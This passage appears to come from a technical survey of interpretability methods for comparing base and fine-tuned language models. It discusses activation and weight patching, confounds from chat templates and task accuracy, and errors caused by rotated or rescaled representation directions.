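The top heads had nearly identical effects on the new responses, so their effects are not artefacts of selection. In every model, the top three heads were also among the 5% that attend most to the empty reasoning block. But the last column shows that the heads' percentage effects can't be read as separate shares of the shift. Changing one head's output can alter the heads after it, so the percentages may count the same change twice, and some heads have negative effects.

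The 44% measures a change in the model's internal state, which is less closely linked to accuracy than that figure might suggest. In a separate experiment on the largest model, Zhu and colleagues let the trained model write its own answers while they replaced part of its state, at almost every layer, with the original model's values on the same tokens. Replacing an eight-dimensional subspace that distinguishes the two modes removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Copying the trained model's values for that subspace into the original model transferred 50% of the gain. Replacing only the direction $v$ removed 22%, the same as replacing eight high-variance directions used as a control. Head 19 in layer 18 therefore reproduces 44% of a shift along a direction that, alone, accounts for no more of the gain than the control. Restoring this head's original output in the trained model and measuring accuracy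 would show how much the gain depends on the head.

### Separating a head's own weights from its inputs

A head's output can change after tuning even if its own weights stay the same, because earlier layers now send it something different. Copying the output transfers both kinds of change at once. To separate them, the researcher can combine each model's weights for the head with each model's inputs. For head A, the difference between its writes on the clean and corrupted prompts might be:

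| | Inputs from the base model | Inputs from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Tuned weights | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Copying A's output from the tuned model into the base model transfers the full increase of 1.3. Copying only A's weights gives an increase of 0.2, since the tuned weights still receive the base model's inputs. In the tuned model, restoring A's base weights would lower the difference by 0.7, from 2.5 to 1.8. The new weights account for 0.2 of the change with the base model's inputs and 0.7 with the tuned model's, and a researcher should report both.

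Zhu and colleagues made a related calculation for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If training changes a matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ and its input from $x$ to $x'$, its output changes by

$$W(x' - x) + \Delta W\,x'.$$

More than 99% of the shift along $v$ came from the first term, the old matrix acting on a new input. Changes to the heads' weights could still have mattered, because an attention head's matrix in this term is its output projection, whose input already reflects any change to the head's query, key and value matrices. When the researchers kept only the weight changes in matrices that don't write to the residual stream, accuracy rose from the original model's 0.189 to 0.343, which is 64% of the gain to the fully trained model's 0.431. Keeping only the changes in the matrices that write to the stream gave 0.250, or 25% of the gain. The researchers also caution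 that the first term will usually dominate when a small update spreads through a large network.

#### Weight patching on instruction following

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, moved weights directly from tuned models into base ones. They studied Llama pairs with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on six kinds of instruction, such as to avoid commas or to write in capital letters. For each instruction, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's states with and without it, at a layer where adding the resulting vector made the base model comply more often. Their score for a component $c$ is the average over prompts of

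$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the model's state and that vector. They calculated the same score for activation patching, copying the component's output instead of its weights.

On the capital-letters task in the smallest pair of models, activation patching mainly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly selected MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced compliance more, and restoring them recovered much more of it. We would expect this pattern if tuning mainly changed the neurons' output, which the heads then pass on. A researcher who used only activation patching could find the heads that feed the bottleneck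 and wrongly conclude that tuning had created the instruction signal in those heads.

Sun and colleagues offer further support by tracing which neurons supply the top 20 heads. On average, about 35% of the traced neurons were also among those found by weight patching, and the figure was about 55% for the best-matching head. Some of this overlap arises because the two methods score neurons in similar ways. Testing every neuron exactly would have taken over a day for one task in the smallest pair, so they screened neurons for weight patching with a gradient estimate, and the tracing score multiplies the same weight changes by a closely related gradient.

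The comparison also favours neurons in two ways. The researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because some models share keys and values between heads. A head that tuning changed through its keys or values would therefore score too low. They also tested only the six instructions for which their method found a usable vector. Instructions that depend on a more diffuse signal, or on several directions, might involve heads differently.

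Scoring components one at a time can miss joint changes here too. Compliance collapsed suddenly when a modest number of the early neurons were removed, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse.

### Differences between the models that can look like changed heads

Base and tuned models differ in ways unrelated to which heads feed a bottleneck, most obviously in how they handle chat templates. A base model may have seen the template's special tokens rarely or never, so its heads may behave oddly at the positions where a tuned model gathers the instruction. Pandere and colleagues avoided this by omitting the template and giving both models identical tokens. Their comparison is fair to the base model, but it doesn't describe a bottleneck that forms at the template's line break in normal use. Testing both models with and without the template is better. If the tuned model's top heads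 change when the template is removed, some of the difference from the base model comes from the format.

Template effects can be especially large at the first token of the response, where many studies measure their outcome. In the Qwen3 models, switching reasoning mode on or off changed the prediction of the first token by 17 to 20 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but later predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token. Zhu and colleagues left out the first token, where the two modes differ most, when they measured the effect of cutting attention to the empty reasoning block. They did so because the model predicts that token at the block's last token, which the cut doesn't affect.

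The base and tuned models may also differ in how well they perform the task. If the base model often fails, its heads may rank low because the behaviour is absent, and the prompts on which it succeeds may be unusually easy. Davidson and colleagues used only successful prompts and dropped tasks on which a model had too few, so two models may not have been compared on the same tasks. With the five best instructions for each task, the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B averaged 71% and 83% accuracy. In OLMo-2-7B the figures were 82% and 84%, yet the base model's instruction vectors still worked less well than the tuned model's. Lower accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain the OLMo-2 result, but it could explain part of the difference in Llama. Using only prompts that both models answer correctly removes the most obvious mismatch, but leaves harder prompts untested.

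The bottleneck may also move to another layer. Davidson and colleagues added function vectors a third of the way through each network, which is layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the base version of that model, the instruction vector worked poorly at layer 11 and best at layer 15. A researcher who tested only layer 11 might conclude that the base model had no usable instruction signal.

#### When the direction itself changes

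Tuning can rotate the direction that carries a variable. Suppose the instruction changes the base model's state by 2 along one direction and the tuned model's state by 2 along another, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. The base model's signal is then 1.2 when measured along the tuned direction, so tuning appears to have strengthened the signal by two-thirds, although its size hasn't changed. Every head that writes to the base direction will also seem to have gained strength.

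Rescaling causes a similar error. If tuning doubled every component's output, all direct writes would double, but normalisation would cancel the change before it reached the next block. Comparing each head's share of the readout, or dividing writes by the size of the state, avoids this error.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's states. One measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when texts with similar states before fine-tuning also have similar states after it. In OLMo-2-32B, it stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 by the end. The distance between the average states before and after fine-tuning was below 1 through most of the network and exceeded 12 in the last few layers.

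A direction may not carry over between the models even when alignment is high, because rotating every state in the same way would change the directions but leave this measure at exactly 1. Cosine similarity between the two models' states for the same text does respond to rotation. It also fell most sharply in the final layers, so directions from late layers are the riskiest to reuse. However, Zhao and colleagues averaged states over whole texts for these comparisons, so a direction at one template token needs to be checked separately.

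Fitting the direction on only one model biases the result toward that model's representations. Sun and colleagues fitted theirs on the tuned model, so a component scores well if it makes the base model's state resemble the tuned model's. A base model that represents the instruction along another direction would seem to lack it. Zhu and colleagues fitted $v$ on the original model, which suits their question because the trained model's states then can't shape the direction used to judge them. But this misses anything new that training added along other directions. In the largest model, the part of the shift perpendicular to $v$ was slightly longer than the part along it (0.58 and 0.56 times the length of $v$).

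A researcher can reduce this dependence by estimating the direction separately in each model, $d_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{tuned}}$, from the same prompts, and then measuring both readouts in both models. The cosine between the directions measures how far tuning rotated them, and editing each readout in each model shows which one controls that model's behaviour. If a head's contribution grows along both directions, rotation is unlikely to explain the growth. If it grows along $d_{\text{tuned}}$ and shrinks by a similar amount along $d_{\text{base}}$, the head may be writing the same information in a new direction, and the researcher can then test whether later layers now read that information along $d_{\text{tuned}}$.
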